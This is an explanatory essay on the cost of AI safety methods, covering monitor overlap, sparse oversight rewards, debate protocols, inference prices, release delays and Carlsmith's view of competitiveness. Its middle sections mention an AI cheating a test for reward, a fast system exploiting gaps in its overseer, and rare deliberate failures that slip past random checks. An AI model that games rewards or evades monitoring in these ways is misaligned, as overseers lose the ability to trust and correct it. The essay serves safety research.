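When a developer combines safety methods, their safety gains may not add up as fully as their taxes. Two monitors that each catch 80% of violations will together catch 96% if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% if they miss the same violations. The tax includes both monitors in either case, so the developer should measure each method's safety gain with all the other methods running.

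### The same tax in a different setting

Leike thought even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market. Christiano suspected that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or perhaps twice as much, because people can coordinate to some extent and there are other safeguards. He still wanted researchers to aim for no overhead.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike made an exception for AI that does alignment research, where work costing 1% of a model's development and taxed at 1,000% comes to 11%. In general, if the work would take a share *w* of the development cost and the tax is *t*, the total is *w*(1 + *t*), which is very sensitive to *w*:

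| Cost of alignment work before tax (% of development) | With a 100% tax | With a 1,000% tax | With a 10,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 10 | 20 | 110 | 1,010 |

Leike wrote that a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for this kind of research. A hundredfold tax would be acceptable only if the research were very cheap before the tax. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the new model, using a weight-sparse model, which needs 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute, would raise that to between one and ten times the cost of developing the new model.

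Leike's warning about compounding applies if each model loses more performance than the last and then has to do the alignment work for its successor. Suppose the work before tax is always 1% of development cost, but the total multiplier doubles with each generation, from 11 to 22, 44 and 88. The work then rises from 11% of development cost to 88% by the fourth generation. If the multiplier stays at 11, the work stays at 11% of development cost.

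The calculation is different if researchers need to find only one solution that works for every later generation, because society then needs to raise enough money to pay for the discovery only once. Suppose the discovery would cost $1 billion without the tax and $11 billion with a 1,000% tax. If society could raise $50 billion, the tax would waste money but not prevent the discovery. If society could raise only $5 billion, the tax would prevent it.

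In both cases, the developer also has to check how the extra compute affects the schedule. If the research divides into independent experiments, 11 times as many copies of the model can finish it in the same time, but if every step depends on the one before, a month's work could take 11 months.

### Using a slow model to train a fast one

Developers can sometimes replace a large compute overhead at run time with a smaller one during training. Christiano argued that an aligned system only 10% as efficient as an unaligned one could still supervise the training of an efficient aligned system by evaluating its actions. Users would then run only the efficient system, with no extra compute per answer.

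If the fast system uses one unit of compute on each training trial and the slow one uses ten to judge it, judging every trial would raise the average compute per trial from 1 unit to 11, while judging 1% of trials would raise it to 1.1.

Christiano described one way to train on so few judgements. The fast system receives a cheap, imperfect reward *R* on every trial. On a random share ε of trials, the overseer provides a better judgement *A*, and the system receives an additional reward of

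(*A* − *R*)/ε

Suppose a program earns a reward of 6 for passing its tests, but the overseer would give it 4 because it cheated on one of them. If the overseer judges each trial with probability ε = 1%, the correction on a judged trial is (4 − 6)/0.01 = −200. If the overseer judges one of 100 such trials, the system receives 6 on 99 of them and 6 − 200 = −194 on the other. The average is 4, the same reward the overseer would give.

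The drawback is that the reward is noisy. Its standard deviation in this example is about 20, and reducing that to 1 by averaging takes roughly 400 trials. Christiano suggested training another model to predict the overseer's judgement and using its prediction in place of *R*. If the prediction were within 0.2 of the overseer's judgement instead of 2, four trials would be enough.

The savings are also smaller if the fast system might misbehave deliberately but rarely. An overseer that checks 1% of trials at random has a 99% chance of missing any given violation. Christiano acknowledged that rare, deliberate failures limit how far a developer can reduce checking.

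The proposal also needs an overseer whose judgement reflects everything the fast system can work out about what people want. Otherwise, the system could learn to exploit what the overseer misses. Christiano imagined spending several hours on a decision that the system made in a minute, and asking equally powerful AI assistants hundreds of questions. Three hours is 180 times as long as a minute, so if compute rose in proportion, checking even 0.1% of trials would increase compute by 18%. His argument was informal, and he said it was not obvious that the method would succeed.

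### Debate, a method known mainly from theory

Researchers sometimes know how the resources a method needs should grow before anyone knows how much it needs. One example is debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a person decides which model is right. The idea is that the person can judge a hard question by settling one small dispute about it.

In the original 2018 theory of debate, the honest model could need an impossibly long calculation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions that avoid this problem. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs far less.

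In one version, the first model writes out its whole solution, the second points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For a solution of *T* steps, the models' work grows at most in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements stays constant.

This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. When judgements are uncertain, the first model has to estimate how likely a person is to agree with each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of reviewing research on caffeine and learning. If the first model excludes a study as flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree, the other model can challenge the estimate, and the developer then puts that one question to human raters. The number of judgements needed is proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how much small changes in people's answers could change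 the final result.

A constant number can still be very large. The published procedure sets *d* = 150*K* and asks for

192 × *d*² × log 100

judgements of the disputed step. With *K* = 1 and a natural logarithm, this is about 20 million. The number is so high because the judge has to detect an error of about a sixth of a percentage point in the model's estimate. A practical version could presumably use a few hundred raters and accept errors of several percentage points, but the theorem wouldn't cover it. Even the full procedure guarantees only that the judge reaches the right verdict at least 60% of the time. Taking a majority over roughly 130 repetitions would raise that to 99%.

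The bound on compute is even less informative for a developer. It omits the constant that multiplies *T* log *T*, and *T* is the length of a solution that a person could check step by step. An unaligned competitor doesn't need to write such a solution. If its model needs 1,000 steps and a checkable solution takes 10,000, the tax is already 900% before the debate begins. In this scheme, the debate also runs without human judges each time the model answers a user, so it adds compute to every answer, unlike Christiano's overseer. If the second model uses as much compute as the first, the debate at least doubles the total.

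The theorem also assumes that both models can predict human judgement very accurately and that extensive human checking would lead to the right answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) add that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. They designed procedures in which a single model, with no opponent, proves its answer to a judge.

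One procedure applies when an answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. The judge checks a random sample of the judgements, and the number of checks needed is inversely proportional to that fraction. For example, if the answer would hold with up to 1% of the judgements wrong, about 460 checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one error when more than 1% are wrong. When a single error could change the answer, the judge may have to check every judgement.

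This removes the second debater, but it doesn't show that the method needs little compute overall. The remaining model's work is "polynomial", which could mean *T*² steps, or a million times as much work for a solution of a million steps. Developers therefore have good reason to study both approaches, but they don't yet have a figure for the third step of the procedure. The most useful measurement would compare the compute and human labour needed by a trained debate system with those needed by a model that answers directly, at equal accuracy.

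### Can falling prices pay the tax?

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with an AI model fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available token prices, which accounts for newer models often writing more.

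If the price falls by a factor *f* each year, it offsets a cost increase by a factor *m* after

12 × ln *m* / ln *f* months

| Extra inference cost | Months to offset at 5 times a year | Months at 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 44% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000% | 17.9 | 12.5 |

In about four to five months, a customer satisfied with today's model could therefore pay today's price for a version with twice the inference cost. But competitors' costs fall too. If two companies charge $10, one adds a safety measure that doubles its price, and both prices then fall by half, the customer chooses between the safer model at $10 and the other at $5.

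Part of the fall in prices comes from competition between sellers, which doesn't reduce compute. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models to limit this effect, then removed the contribution of cheaper hardware. Better algorithms accounted for a threefold reduction a year, which would offset a doubling in about seven and a half months. The rate also varied with capability. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year among models in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest range. At those rates, offsetting a doubling would take about two and a half months for the highest range and nearly 16 months for the lowest.

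Developers of frontier models face the opposite trend, since the price of running such models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. A safety measure that adds a constant 10% to that price therefore costs more each year.

More recent evidence is less clear. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated how the quality-adjusted price of completing a task changed from April 2025 to July 2026. Its central estimate was a rise, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish a rise from a fall. Two thirds of its observations also relied on token counts measured later than the dates they represented. This doesn't refute the earlier decline, but a developer shouldn't count on falling prices to offset a doubling in cost within five months.

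Better engineering can shrink a tax as well as falling prices can, and it sharply reduced the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers. This kind of improvement narrows the gap with competitors because it applies to the safety measure and not to the competitors' models.

### What a delay costs

Developers can express a delay as the progress that competitors make in the meantime. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8. At that rate, a three-month delay equals about 3.75 points of progress. Epoch AI's later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 gives 3.5.

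Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released eight weeks apart in 2026, scored 157.7 and 161.6, a difference of about four points. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so the four-point loss from a three-month delay is about the smallest difference between two models that the index can reliably detect.

How serious this is depends on which competitor the developer is worried about. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its score of 162.5 was only 0.8 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. At 15 points a year, that lead was equal to less than three weeks of progress. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, scored 5.2 points below Fable 5, or about four months behind. A three-month delay would have left Fable 5 slightly ahead of Kimi K3 but clearly behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

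A single delay also sets a developer back less in the long run than a permanent slowdown. If a developer that normally gains 15 points a year waits three months once, then resumes its normal pace, it stays about four points behind where it would have been. If safety work instead makes every stage of development take 25% longer, the developer gains 12 points a year and is 12 points behind after four years.

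The index can't measure what those points are worth to customers. It also assumes that a delay affects all capabilities equally. A company that postpones a release but keeps improving the model may lose some sales without falling behind technically, whereas a company that pauses training loses sales and falls behind.

### Cheap methods that don't work, and expensive ones that do

A method that does nothing has no alignment tax, so a low tax is no evidence of safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the two separately in *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, which lists six parts of a safety goal: what the AI can do, what it must not do, what people can get it to do, how competitive the method is, how confident they are in all this, and whether the method would also work on more capable models. A tax measurement mostly concerns competitiveness.

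Benchmark scores and inference compute don't include the cost of testing whether a safety method works. Carlsmith points out that an AI can be safe without anyone having verified it, but a developer needs evidence to decide whether to release one. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure. If each test requires a long simulated task and an expert to inspect the result, testing could cost more than applying the method. The result would also cover only tasks like those in the tests.

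Opinions also differ on how competitive a method has to be. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes "fully competitive" safety from "adequately competitive" safety. A fully competitive method would let a careful developer keep up with even an extremely reckless one, which requires an alignment tax close to zero. An adequately competitive method has a tax low enough that people don't lose control of AI, given the actual competitors. Carlsmith considers adequate competitiveness sufficient.

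The second standard is easier to meet but harder to test in advance. A 20% tax might be adequate while all the leading developers are cautious, then inadequate once a reckless company catches up. Developers can also influence how careful their competitors are. Carlsmith notes that nearly everyone has a reason to avoid losing control of AI, so better information about the risk and shared safety techniques could help.

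He also thinks that giving up major benefits could be worthwhile if it sufficiently reduced the risk of an AI takeover. He calls an outcome in which people stay safe but don't get the main benefits of superintelligent AI "costly non-failure". But one of those benefits might be help with making later systems safe, so a tax that left an AI safe but unable to give that help could add to the danger later.

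For less extreme harms, the comparison can be made in money. Suppose a service spends $500 million a year on inference, and the 44% overhead from the earlier example adds $220 million. If the safety measures reduce the annual chance of a $50 billion accident from 2% to 1%, they prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, which is more than they cost. But a company that would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage saves just $50 million, so based on its own finances, it would adopt the measures only if their overhead were below 10%.
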